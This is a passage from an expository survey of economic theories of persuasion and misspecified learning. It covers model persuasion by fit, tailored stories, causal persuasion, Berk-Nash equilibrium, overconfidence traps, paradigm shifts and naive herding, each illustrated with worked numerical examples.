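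They can still end up believing in an effect that does not exist. Suppose an MBA has no effect on earnings, and the two are correlated only because ability and social skills lead to both. A business school tells an employee about one more variable, work experience, which raises earnings but is unrelated to having an MBA. Among people with the same earnings, MBAs and experience are correlated. The employee reasons correctly from true data, but she considers only causal graphs made up of the three variables she has been told about. Among those graphs, the only one that fits the data has experience and the MBA both raising earnings.

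Her employer, who knows that the degree is worthless, has a harder task because he has to tell her about every common cause of MBAs and earnings. Telling her about ability is not enough, because MBAs and earnings remain correlated among people of equal ability, so he has to tell her about social skills too. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that one or two well-chosen variables are often enough to establish a causal link, but that people can go on believing in a false link if even one common cause is missing.

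## Compelling stories: how a wrong interpretation wins by explaining the data

The employee in the MBA example knows exactly how often MBAs, earnings and experience go together. Most people have far less data, perhaps a fund's returns last year or a single election result. So little data leaves room for many interpretations, and someone with a stake is usually ready to offer one. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study what happens when people adopt whichever interpretation best explains what they have seen. They call it *model persuasion* when someone tries to exploit this. The persuader adds no data, but tells people how to interpret the data they already have.

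In their theory the data come first, and both sides see them. The listener has a prior over the possible states of the world and a default model, which she would use if nobody spoke to her. The persuader then proposes a model m of his own. She compares the two by their *fit*, the probability that each model, combined with her prior, gives to the data:

Fit(m) = Σ P(state) · P_m(data | state)

The sum runs over the states, and P_m(data | state) is the probability of the data in that state under model m. She adopts the model with the higher fit, or the persuader's if they tie, and applies Bayes' rule using only that model.

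This listener can judge stories but cannot make them up. In the working paper of the same title, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) compare her to an audience member at a comedy show, who can tell whether a joke is funny but could not have written it. She does not take into account the persuader's motives, or that he chose the story after seeing the data. Persuasion can still help her. For example, a patient who cannot read her own test results may be better off with a doctor's interpretation than with none.

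### Why a good fit limits persuasion

Once the listener has adopted m, Bayes' rule gives her belief in a state as

P_m(state | data) = P(state) · P_m(data | state) / Fit(m)

The probability P_m(data | state) cannot be more than 1, so

P_m(state | data) ≤ P(state) / Fit(m)

Suppose her prior for some state is 20%. A story with a fit of 0.9 can raise her belief in that state to at most 22%, and a story with a fit of 0.4 can raise it to at most 50%. To make her certain, the persuader needs a story with a fit of 0.2 or less. A story with a high fit makes the data unsurprising, so the data give her little reason to change her mind.

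Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example is an investor, Pat, who is thinking of buying an actively managed fund. He believes that 20% of such funds are good, and he will buy this one if he becomes at least 50% confident that it is good. The fund had high returns last year. In his default model, good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad funds 25% of the time. This model's fit is 0.2 · 0.75 + 0.8 · 0.25 = 35%, and his confidence that the fund is good rises to 43%, so he does not buy.

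A broker who wants the sale could tell Pat that only good funds have high returns. If Pat believed this, he would be certain that the fund was good, but good funds are so rare that the story has a fit of only 20%, and he finds his own model more plausible. The broker does better with a weaker claim, that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This story has a fit of 35%, which ties with Pat's default. His confidence rises to 57%, and he buys. If he had thought that only 10% of funds were good, his default would have had a fit of 30%, and no story could have raised his confidence above 33%.

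The broker has more freedom when Pat's own model explains the data badly. Suppose the returns were very high, which in Pat's default model happens to 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones. The default then has a fit of 7%. The broker can claim that good funds always have very high returns and bad funds never do. That claim has a fit of 20%, so this time Pat believes it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

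A story that convinces one listener can dissuade another. Oscar gives the fund a 40% chance of being good and thinks high returns occur 64% of the time regardless of its quality. To persuade him, the broker has to match that 64%, and the strongest story that does so has bad funds earning high returns 40% of the time. Pat also finds this story more plausible than his own, but it leaves him only 38% confident that the fund is good. If Pat's prior had been 25%, he would have bought the fund on his default model, but overhearing the pitch to Oscar would have dissuaded him. The broker would therefore rather speak to them separately.

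### Why the true model can lose

A listener may start with the true model and still abandon it. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Under the true model, every company has the same probability of success, and an investor initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This model gives the exact history a probability of 1/60, or 1.7%, and implies a 57% chance that the sixth company will succeed. The entrepreneur's backer falsely claims that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. That story raises the chance of another success to 80%, and it gives the history a probability of 1/3 · 1/4, or 8.3%, five times as high as under the true model.

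The fit rule has some protection against complicated stories. Fit averages over all the values a parameter could take, so a model with more parameters spreads its probability over more possible histories and gives less to each. Ambuehl and colleagues describe this effect, known as the Bayesian Occam's razor. For example, if the only data are two failures, a model with a single fixed probability of success has a fit of 1/3, while a model with a fresh probability for each company has a fit of 1/4.

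The rule does not protect against a persuader who tries many stories and presents the best. The change in the entrepreneur's fortunes could have come after any of the first four companies, and the backer picked the place that best fit the record. A careful investor would test the claim that there was a change somewhere, averaging the fit over all four places. The history is then about 2.3 times as probable with a change as without one, instead of five times. If she thought such changes happened to fewer than about 30% of entrepreneurs, she would still conclude that there was probably no change.

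Noise makes the problem worse, because under a true model of noisy data every particular history is improbable. Suppose a share price has gone up or down at random on each of the last ten days, so that each possible sequence has a probability of 1/1,024. A persuader claims that this exact sequence always comes before a crash and never occurs otherwise. If the listener's prior for a crash is 1%, the story has a fit of 1%, about ten times that of the truth, and she becomes certain that a crash is coming. If she had looked only at the number of rises, and there had been five, the truth would have had a fit of 24.6%, and no better-fitting story could have raised her probability of a crash above about 4%. The persuader's influence therefore depends on how much incidental detail she thinks a story should explain.

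Few people would accept such a blatant story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam agree that it is unrealistic to assume listeners will consider every possible model, and they use that assumption to find the limit of persuasion. The entrepreneur could persuade an investor that open-minded that the chance of success is as high as 99%, compared with 80% for an investor who will consider only stories about a change. But milder versions are common in finance. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a popular way of reading price charts, which assumes a share bounces between a floor and a ceiling, made Amazon's price movements in January 2019 four times as probable as a random walk did. The analyst had chosen the floor and ceiling after seeing the prices. Another analyst used the same month's prices to recommend betting against the share.

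Schwartzstein and Sunderam's longest-running case is *Good to Great*, Jim Collins's 2001 management book. Collins picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the share returns available at the time were eight times as probable if the companies had made a leap from good to great than if they had been lucky. Over nearly two decades of later returns, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and including those years makes the leap the less probable explanation. The book was still a bestseller in 2016 and 2017. Collins replied to critics that a company can stop doing what made it great, which is a new story fitted to the new data.

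More data therefore protect the listener only if they are hard to reinterpret. Enough data with one agreed meaning will reveal the truth and prevent the persuader from misleading the listener. Data that are open to interpretation help the persuader, because the true model explains their exact details less well as the record grows. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a presidential candidate's long career, which both supporters and opponents can use to make their case. A candidate's age of 29 is not open to interpretation in this way, since it rules out the presidency.

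Having to stay consistent over time does not constrain a persuader much more. He can say that nothing can be learned yet because events so far were bound to happen, and then produce his preferred story just before the listener has to decide. Suspicion only partly protects the listener. If she demands a closer fit to the data from a biased source, she will reject some false stories, but she will also learn less from the data whenever that source has the better interpretation.

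### What happens when persuaders compete

A second persuader with the opposite interest may not correct the first. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a jury can learn nothing from the evidence when lawyers compete by interpreting it, whereas economic theory often predicts that the jury will learn everything when they compete by disclosing it.

Suppose the prosecutor's story has raised the jurors' belief in the defendant's guilt. By the bound above, its fit must be less than 1. The defence can reply that the evidence would have looked the same whether or not the defendant was guilty. That story gives the evidence a probability of 1 in both states, so no other story can fit better, and it returns the jurors to their prior. The prosecutor can use the same reply against any story that lowers their belief. If the jurors will consider any interpretation, the prior is the only belief that a better-fitting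 story cannot overturn, and they reach the verdict they would have reached without the evidence. Similarly, an investor who hears from both a supporter and a critic of the entrepreneur goes back to believing that the chance of success is 50%.

A lone persuader can make people overreact to evidence, while opposed persuaders can make them ignore it. This might help explain why opinions on subjects such as climate change seem so fixed, even though a single conversation can sometimes change a person's mind. Peers who swap stories without trying to persuade anyone can also drift back towards their priors. Opposed persuaders have a weaker effect if jurors refuse to reinterpret some facts, such as blood on the defendant's hands. Timing also matters, because if the prosecutor speaks first and the jurors have adopted her conclusion as their new starting point before the defence replies, the defence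 may be unable to undo it.

Someone who wants the audience to reach the right conclusion may protect it better with a false model than with the true one. The true model of the entrepreneur's record has a fit of 1.7%, which allows a rival to push the forecast as high as 99%. A false model leads to exactly the same beliefs but fits 29 times as well, because it makes the record look much less accidental than it was. Against that model, the rival can push the forecast no higher than 76%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that climate scientists have this difficulty, because admitting that some of the variation in temperature is noise leaves room for a rival who claims to explain all of it.

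### Stories told before the data arrive

Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, considers a persuader who must speak before the event or who never learns what the listener has seen. He cannot fit one story to the data, but he can offer several and let the listener later choose the one that fits best.

Under any single model, beliefs must average back to the prior. If good news would make a person more confident, bad news has to make her less so. With two models available, her beliefs no longer have to average back to the prior, because different news can lead her to adopt different models. In Aina's example, Bob is running for president. According to the official account, the reported result is right 99% of the time. Bob's party claims the election is rigged, so that if he really wins, the count will show it only 1% of the time, and if he really loses, the count will be random. The table shows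 two voters who have heard both accounts.

| Prior that Bob is the rightful winner | Reported result | Fit of the official account | Fit of the rigging story | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Bob wins | 70% | 16% | 99.6% |
| 70% | Bob loses | 30% | 84% | 82% |
| 30% | Bob wins | 30% | 35% | 0.8% |
| 30% | Bob loses | 70% | 65% | 0.4% |

The first voter becomes more confident in Bob whatever the result, and the second becomes less confident. Anyone with a prior above one third trusts the count if Bob wins and calls it rigged if he loses, while anyone with a prior below one third does the reverse. The two voters heard the same stories, saw the same result and chose by the same rule, yet no result could have brought them closer together. Economists often assume confirmation bias in their models, but here it follows from the fit rule.

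The persuader's influence through such stories is limited. Any one story's fits to all the possible results add up to 1. After each result, the voter adopts a story that fits it at least as well as any other, so the fits of the adopted stories must add up to at least 1. Suppose Bob's party wanted to make the second voter, with her prior of 30%, certain of his victory after either result. Each story could then have a fit of at most 0.3, for a total of 0.6, which is less than the required 1. If one story makes her certain, the other needs a fit of at least 0.7, and can raise her belief to no more than 0.3/0.7, or 43%. But two stories with a fit of 0.5 each are enough to make a voter with a prior of 50% certain after either result.

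Aina proves that a persuader can induce a set of beliefs if and only if the highest fits that could produce them add up to at least 1. People are therefore easiest to manipulate when they have no strong opinion and when many different results are possible. With four possible results, even the voter with a prior of 30% could become certain of Bob's victory whichever result occurs.

A trusted default model helps, but it does not prevent polarization. In another of Aina's examples, everyone starts out believing that scientific studies of smoking are 99% reliable. A lobby then claims that scientists go looking for harm, so studies find it 50% of the time if smoking is dangerous and 70% of the time if it is not. If someone who believes there is a 30% chance that smoking is dangerous reads a study that finds harm, the lobby's story fits the finding better than her default, and her belief falls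 to 23%. If the study finds no harm, her default fits better, so she trusts the study and her belief falls almost to zero. For someone with a prior of 70%, both findings raise the belief that smoking is dangerous.

Aina finds a similar pattern in surveys from the 2020 US presidential election. Donald Trump had repeatedly said before the election that the vote might be rigged. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own vote would be counted accurately grew from 10.9 percentage points before the election to 51.7 points after it. Republicans also had much less confidence in their state's count where Trump had narrowly lost than where he had narrowly won. The theory predicts this if most voters expected their own candidate to win, as polls suggest they did. But most voters also wanted their candidate to win, so the figures would have been much the same if people had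 chosen the more comforting story.

### A listener who rules out the rivals

The listeners in Burkovskaya and Starkov's *Causal Persuasion* have perfect data, so noise cannot mislead them. The persuader influences them by choosing which variables to mention. A *naive* listener accepts any causal graph that is consistent with the data, so a business school can convince him that MBAs raise earnings just by pointing out that the two are correlated. The employee in the MBA example is *sophisticated*, meaning she accepts the claim only if it holds in every graph consistent with the data.

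Work experience persuades her because it rules out the reverse story. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, people with more experience, who earn more, would also be more likely to have one, but in the records they are not. A single variable that affects the outcome and is unrelated to the supposed cause is enough to establish a link. Two variables can also establish one if they are unrelated to each other and affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, but this works only when the link is real.

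To remove a false link, the persuader has to disclose every common cause, and there might be dozens, far more than the employer's two variables, ability and social skills. Burkovskaya and Starkov apply this to the belief that immigration raises crime. Causal studies find no overall effect, but immigrants often settle in poor urban areas, and anyone who cannot account for all such factors will still see a correlation. Researchers can learn from a natural experiment that there is no effect without identifying the common causes, so the result does not give the public an explanation to replace the old one.

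A persuader cannot make the sophisticated listener accept a link between two uncorrelated variables. She also will not mistake an effect for its cause, because whichever variables the persuader reveals, at least one graph consistent with the data keeps every true causal direction among them. For the same reason, nobody can convince her that two variables are causally unrelated when one affects the other. If she already holds a story that leaves things out but gets every causal direction right, the persuader cannot talk her out of it.

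Naive listeners lack some of these protections. Suppose one of them correctly believes that Y causes X, but his story also contains an unrelated mistake. A persuader can expose the mistake, and the listener then rejects the whole story and accepts a replacement in which X causes Y. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this persuasion by nitpicking.

Who speaks first also matters. Suppose the employer speaks to the employee before the school does and tells her about a lottery for MBA scholarships. Winners are more likely to take the degree but earn no more than losers, so she concludes that the degree does not raise earnings. The only explanation she has left for the correlation is that high earners choose to take MBAs. This is also false, but it protects her from the school's campaign. When she later hears about experience, no graph of the variables she knows about fits all the data, so the school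 has no consistent story to offer. If the school speaks first, the lottery does not help the employer, who then has to disclose both common causes.

All of this depends on the listener never suspecting a hidden common cause. If she allowed for one, the school's evidence would show only that earnings do not lead to MBAs, and the lottery would show only that MBAs do not lead to earnings. From the two together, she would correctly conclude that something else causes both. Burkovskaya and Starkov acknowledge that such a listener could work out the correct structure, but they leave her out of the main theory because a hidden cause can explain any data, and she would need a further rule to choose among such explanations.

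### Hope, fit and exclusion

The three rules for adopting a story lead to different mistakes:

| Rule | What the listener adopts | Errors it allows | What limits the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | The story and policy that promise most | Exaggerated faith in what a policy or one's own effort can achieve | The cost of acting on the story, and the true record of past choices and outcomes |
| Fit | The story that makes the data most probable | Seeing patterns in noise; ignoring real evidence when persuaders compete | The prior divided by the fit |
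| Exclusion of rivals | A causal claim that holds in every graph consistent with the data | Taking a correlation with a hidden common cause for an effect | The true direction of causation |

Interest rates and inflation illustrate how the three kinds of voter differ. The borrowing-cost story and the central-bank story explain the data equally well. A hopeful voter who wants both cheap loans and stable prices picks the borrowing-cost story because, if it is true, cutting rates will bring both. A voter who judges stories by how well they fit the data has no reason to prefer either, so anyone who explains some detail slightly better can win her over. A voter who insists on ruling out the alternatives accepts neither story until she hears about a third variable.

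Errors under the hope rule always make the policy that the listener supports look better than it is. The fit rule can spread pessimistic errors, such as the false warning of a crash, just as easily as optimistic ones. It also tends to favour the last speaker, since a new story only has to fit the data slightly better than the current one. This advantage ends once somebody says that the data were inevitable, because no later story can fit better. The exclusion rule favours the first speaker, because listeners keep a claim they have accepted until the data contradict it.

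People probably use more than one of these rules. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite laboratory evidence that many people rely entirely on the best-fitting model, while Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which three fifths of participants consistently rejected causal models that the data contradicted. How to correct a false belief depends on which rule a person uses. More observations help a listener who goes by fit, if their meaning is hard to dispute. They don't help the sophisticated employee, who already has perfect data on the variables she knows about and needs to hear about the missing ones. Nor do they help Eliaz and Spiegler's hopeful public, which has a complete record of every relevant variable and still prefers the false stories.

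## Where a single learner with a wrong model ends up

Hope, fit and the exclusion of rivals are all ways of choosing between stories, but many people never choose. They take one model for granted and use each new observation to estimate whatever it leaves open. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, as data accumulate, such a learner's belief concentrates on the candidate versions of the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If one of the candidates is true, its divergence is zero and she learns the truth. Otherwise, she becomes certain of the closest one.

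The learner who considered only success rates of 50% and 80% became almost certain of 80% when the true rate was 70%. Suppose the true rate is 60% instead. The divergence for the 50% candidate is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020, and for the 80% candidate it is about 0.105. After 100 trials with 60 successes, she favours 50% by about 4,700 to 1. She would become certain of 50% at any true rate between 50% and about 66.1%, even at 66%, which is closer to 80%.

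Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the general formula. As in the coin example, each observation moves the log odds between two candidates by the difference between their divergences, on average. After t observations, then,

odds on θ₁ against θ₂ ≈ prior odds · exp(t · [K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)])

where K is a candidate's divergence from the truth. The exponent keeps growing, so the closer candidate eventually overwhelms any prior that gave it a chance.

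### When the learner's own choices produce the data

Berk's learner only watches. Most people also act on what they believe, and their actions affect what they see next. For this case Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, in which two conditions hold together. The learner's actions are the best ones given her belief, and her belief contains only the candidates closest to the truth, where closeness now depends on what she does:

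K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · D(true outcomes of x ‖ outcomes of x under θ)

Here σ(x) is how often she takes action x. An action she never takes has no weight in the sum, so the data don't correct her beliefs about it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the stable outcomes of many other learning processes with wrong models are also Berk-Nash equilibria.

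One of their examples, which they trace to a story by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. The instructor does not know about regression to the mean and expects each student to repeat the first performance, apart from noise and the effect of her feedback. If she honestly praises above-average performances and criticises the rest, she sees students improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and decline by the same amount after praise.

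She therefore starts to criticise students who did slightly better than average. How far she goes depends on how much she dislikes giving dishonest feedback. If dishonest feedback lowers her payoff by about 1.8 times the distance between the performance and the average, she eventually praises only the top 16%. After performances that good, students' results fall by 1.5 standard deviations on average, so praise now looks almost twice as harmful as it did when she was honest.

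### Why behaviour may never settle

A learner can also keep cycling between choices. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist charges a price of either 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in more revenue, 68 instead of 20. He correctly thinks that demand is a straight line, but he is sure that demand at a price of zero is between 33 and 40 units and that it falls by between 3 and 3.5 units each time the price rises by 1. True demand is 42 units at a price of zero and falls by 4.

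Suppose he charges 2 for a long time. The closest line he allows is 40 − 3 · price, which correctly predicts sales at 2 but implies that he would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100. He tries the high price and sells 2 units. If he kept charging 10, he would come to believe lines that correctly predict sales at that price. All of those lines make the low price look better, so neither price can last.

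In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the high price in one period out of 36, just often enough to make the two prices look equally good to him. After each disappointing result at the high price, he goes back to the low price. That result then makes up a shrinking share of his record until the high price looks better again. Nyarko described cycles of this kind in 1991. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies the share of time that such learners spend on each action. If they ignore the value of experimenting, then in many applications the shares that can last are those of a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

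### Overconfidence that makes itself worse

The monopolist's mistakes did him little harm. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes a learner whose mistakes harm her much more. She is certain that her ability is higher than it is, and is trying to learn about something else that affects her results, such as a teammate's ability.

To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a manager and her teammate each have an ability of 50. The team's average output is the sum of their abilities, minus 0.8 for each point of difference between his ability and the responsibility she gives him. (The theory requires a smooth penalty, but rounding off the corner at zero would barely change the results.) She believes her own ability is 59. At first she correctly guesses that his is 50, so she gives him 50 points of responsibility and expects an output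 of 109, but the team produces 100.

If she could not change his responsibilities, she would conclude that his ability is 45, and no harm would follow. But she can, so she cuts them to 45. Output falls to 96 instead of the 104 she expected, so she blames him again and cuts further. This continues until she believes that his ability is 5 and the team produces 64, as she expects. Her overconfidence of 9 points has lowered the team's output by 36.

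| Manager's belief about her own ability (truth: 50) | Belief about teammate if his responsibilities are fixed at 50 | Belief about teammate if she can change them | Output if she can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 45 | 5 | 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 41 | 95 | 55 | 96 |

An underconfident manager does much better. The results exceed her expectations, so she overrates her teammate and gives him too much to do. When output falls, she learns that he is not as good as she had thought. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this kind of setting an underconfident person never loses more than the amount of her underconfidence, while an overconfident person's loss can be any multiple of her overconfidence.

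The overconfident manager's error grows with the penalty for delegating wrongly, because a bigger penalty lowers output more each time and gives her more bad results to blame on her teammate. If the penalty were 0.5 per point instead of 0.8, she would stop at a belief of 32 and an output of 91. She may also give up too soon, for example by leaving for a job worth 70 when she could have had 100 where she was.

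Her wrong model harms her only because the right decision depends on each ability separately. If it depended only on their sum, she would conclude that the teammate's ability was 41, get the total right and choose well. Being unable to tell the two causes apart would protect her in that case, although standard theories of learning treat it as a handicap.

Heidhues and colleagues see the same pattern in managers who respond to disappointing work with closer control, which demotivates their staff. They suggest it could also apply to governments that crack down on drugs or turn against globalisation, though they know of no compelling direct evidence that politicians are overconfident. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test that supports the theory. Biased participants' beliefs were not corrected when they were allowed to experiment, and sometimes became worse.

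The most questionable assumption is that the manager never doubts her own ability. Heidhues and colleagues defend it by citing psychological evidence that people strongly resist lowering their opinion of themselves. They also show that she reaches the same belief about her teammate if she starts out unsure of her ability but overestimates her own contribution. In *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, Lemoine (2018) lets people learn about their ability without such a bias. If people try harder when they are confident and effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident.

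### Why the learner does not notice

Bayes' rule compares candidate models with one another but does not test whether any of them fits the data well enough. The learner who is certain of a 50% success rate would see her mistake if she counted her successes, because a rate of 50% produces 60 or more successes in 100 trials less than 3% of the time. The monopolist correctly predicts his average revenue even though his equilibrium belief is wrong about sales at both prices, so he would have to check his sales at each price to find the error.

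The manager would pass a much stricter test. In the long run she predicts average output correctly, and the variation around it exactly matches the random noise she expects. Her early records, from when she delegated more, contradict her beliefs, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. She would discover her error at once if she gave her teammate 50 points of responsibility again, because she would expect an output of 28 and get 100. But she has no reason to try something she expects to go so badly.

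### When a better model takes over

A learner who has heard of another model may notice more. In Ba (2021), *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, the learner uses one model and keeps a rival in reserve. She regularly calculates the *Bayes factor*, the rival's fit divided by her current model's fit, and switches to the rival if it rises above a threshold greater than 1. She can switch back later by the same rule.

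Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every rival, including the true one, if and only if it has a *self-confirming equilibrium* in which the learner can settle. In such an equilibrium, the model correctly predicts the results of every action she keeps taking, though it may be wrong about the alternatives. The overconfident manager is in this position. Suppose a rival model correctly puts her ability at 50. Once her teammate has only 5 points of responsibility, both models predict an output of 64. Her model explains this output by his incompetence, and the rival explains it by her wasting his talent. More data of the same kind will not show which model is right.

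To keep her wrong model, she must also start out fairly sure of her teammate's ability. If she is unsure, she delegates a lot at first, and the rival model predicts output better the whole time she is cutting back. Ba shows that when the learner's prior is too spread out, some rival will always make her abandon a wrong model. But if she is 90% sure from the beginning that his ability is 5, she gives him 5 points of responsibility straight away. If the rival model treats every whole number from 0 to 100 as equally likely for his ability, her model's fit settles permanently at about 91 times the rival's. In a later version, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba concludes that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can outlast complex correct ones.

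These results help explain why some errors are more common than others. In Ba's analysis, extreme pessimism about the stock market is more persistent than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out of the market and learn nothing, while optimists invest and discover their mistake. Overconfidence is also more likely to survive than underconfidence, and does more harm, largely because the false beliefs it produces reinforce themselves.

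Evidence can also stop arriving after a learner switches models. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, applies Ba's rule to buyers who rely on a seller's quality test but suspect that it is worthless. A run of bad purchases can make the suspicion fit the evidence better than the truth does, and the buyers then stop buying. They still see test results but no longer learn the quality of the goods. Both theories predict the same test results, so the buyers see no evidence that would lead them to resume buying. If they could also learn the quality of goods they did not buy, they would settle on the correct theory in the long run.

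More errors survive if the learner considers only rival models that differ slightly from her own and belong to the same family, such as other straight-line demand curves. If she considers too many rivals, noise can again make the true model lose, so Ba sets a higher threshold for switching as the number of rivals grows.

Ba also reviews theories in which an error's survival depends on something other than fit. In some, models spread when the people who use them earn more. The overconfident manager's model would then be less likely to spread, because her team produces 64 when others produce 100, but in games against other people a false belief can sometimes raise earnings. In a theory by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, people would recognise that their model is wrong if they saw something implausible enough, but they pay attention only to data that are relevant under that model. A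 manager who thinks that her teammate's ability is the only unknown may never look at how output changed with his responsibilities.

### When several explanations fit equally well

If two candidates are equally close to the truth, Berk's theorem does not determine which one the learner comes to believe. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) resolves this for models with a continuous range of candidates. Bayesian updating favours explanations that need fewer coincidences, and those whose coincidences do not have to hold exactly.

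Jin's main example is a worker whose career has stalled. The worker attributes this to her ability q and her circumstances c, such as her manager and how well her role suits her, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Under her model, one measure of her success averages q(c − d), where d is a threshold set by the job, and another averages q(q − c). Both measures actually average zero. Two explanations fit these data perfectly. In the first, which Jin calls self-blame, the worker has no ability (q = 0) and her circumstances could be anything. In the second, which Jin calls circumstance-blame, she does have ability, but it and her circumstances both equal d exactly.

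Self-blame requires only one of q and c to be near a particular value, while circumstance-blame requires both to be. Each combination of q and c is a point in a square, and after t observations the worker has effectively ruled out every point with a divergence much larger than 1/t. The remaining points near self-blame form a strip along one edge, whose width, and therefore area, shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Those near circumstance-blame form a disc whose radius shrinks at that rate, so its area shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The odds on self-blame therefore grow in proportion to √t.

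This happens slowly. Suppose d is 0.5, the worker starts with a flat prior, the noise in each measure has a variance of 1, and both measures average exactly zero in her data. The odds in favour of self-blame are then about 10 to 1 after 10,000 observations and nearly 100 to 1 after a million. The learner in the 60% example reached 4,700 to 1 after 100 observations. Over a normal career, the worker's prior would probably matter more than the number of coincidences.

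More generally, the probability near an explanation shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−λ), and the explanation with the smallest λ wins. In the simplest cases,

λ = ½ · (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + …)

with one term for each coincidence. The *robustness* ρ of a coincidence is larger if the explanation still fits well when the coincidence holds only approximately. In the example every ρ is 1, so λ is ½ for self-blame and 1 for circumstance-blame. But suppose the worker's model has (c − d)³ and (q − c)³ in place of c − d and q − c, so that small mismatches hardly matter. Each of the two coincidences behind circumstance-blame then has a robustness of 3, its λ falls to ⅓, and it beats self-blame.

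Jin defines a *singular equilibrium* as an action that is best under some belief confined to the winning explanations. This rules out some Berk-Nash equilibria. In one of them, the worker keeps paying to try a supposedly less demanding kind of job, with equally poor results, and justifies this by believing that her ability and circumstances both happen to exactly equal the new job's threshold. She could not keep believing this in the long run.

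Sometimes no singular equilibrium exists, and behaviour cycles even though the learner's model is correct. In one of Jin's examples, the worker believes that scientific talent makes people worse managers. As a scientist, she gradually concludes that she has no talent, so she moves into management. There she learns that she has talent, returns to science, and starts to blame herself again. With a correct model, cycling requires an exact coincidence in the truth, so it is unlikely.

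Jin also lets the worker use Ba's rule to switch between two models, one that allows only low ability and one that allows only high ability. In the original version of the example, she always ends up with the low-ability model, whatever her priors, threshold and starting point. Priors determine the outcome in Ba's main analysis because each model has a finite number of candidates, so a correct model gives the truth some prior probability. When candidates form a continuum, no single candidate has any probability, and the number and robustness of the coincidences determine the outcome instead.

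If the worker chose the more hopeful explanation, she would blame her circumstances, because she could then expect to do better in a less demanding job. Both explanations match the record equally well, so fit alone gives her no reason to prefer either. Bayesian updating still leads her to favor one, even if she has no preference for simplicity, and in the original example she favors the more pessimistic one.

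The worker comes to doubt circumstance-blame because her prior is spread over the whole square and gives very little weight to the area around one exact point. A storyteller could overcome that doubt by offering her a model in which her ability and circumstances are both exactly 0.5. That model has no parameters to estimate, so it is not penalized for the coincidences it requires, and by Ba's rule it would eventually replace her own more flexible model.

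## Learning from others with a wrong idea of how they choose

The monopolist and the overconfident manager learn from sales and output. Someone who learns from other people's choices also needs a model of what those people knew, whom they had been watching and what they wanted. In an ordinary cascade, everyone's model is correct, so confidence stays modest, at 84.5% for an onlooker in the restaurant example, and a single new piece of evidence can end the copying. If people are mistaken about why others choose as they do, watching the same herd can make them certain.

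### Counting the first opinion again and again

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study people who treat each earlier choice as reflecting only the chooser's private evidence. These people overlook that the chooser was also watching those before her. Eyster and Rabin regard this as a lapse of attention rather than a considered view that nobody else learns from others.

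In the restaurant queue, naive people make the same choices as rational ones but draw different conclusions. If ten people in a row choose A, a rational onlooker's odds on A reach 49 to 9 after the first two choices and stay there. A naive onlooker treats the ten choices as independent signals and arrives at odds of nearly 4,800 to 1. One new signal in favour of B would stop a rational herd, but it lowers the naive onlooker's odds only to about 2,050 to 1, and they rise again when the next person chooses A.

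The restaurant setting might itself be the problem, because a choice between A and B conveys so little. Eyster and Rabin therefore concentrate on a much richer setting, in which each person's action reveals exactly how confident she is and private signals can be arbitrarily strong. Rational people always learn the truth in this setting. Each person only needs to combine her own signal with the latest action, which already reflects all the evidence so far.

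Suppose we measure signals in log odds, so that evidence adds up, and positive numbers favour the true option. The first person has a misleading signal of −2, and everyone after her has a signal of +1.

| Person | Own signal | Correct total so far | Naive person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 | −8 |
| 6 | +1 | +3 | −16 |

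The third person adds the −2 and −1 she has seen to her own +1 and gets −2. The second person's −1 already included the first person's −2, so the third person counts that signal twice. The fourth person adds the −2, −1 and −2 she has seen to her own +1 and gets −4. In terms of the original signals, her total is 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄, when it should be s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = +1. She is 98% sure of the false option, although the four signals together make the true one 73% likely.

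For person t in the line, the general formula is

belief = sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + 2sₜ₋₂ + 4sₜ₋₃ + … + 2ᵗ⁻² · s₁

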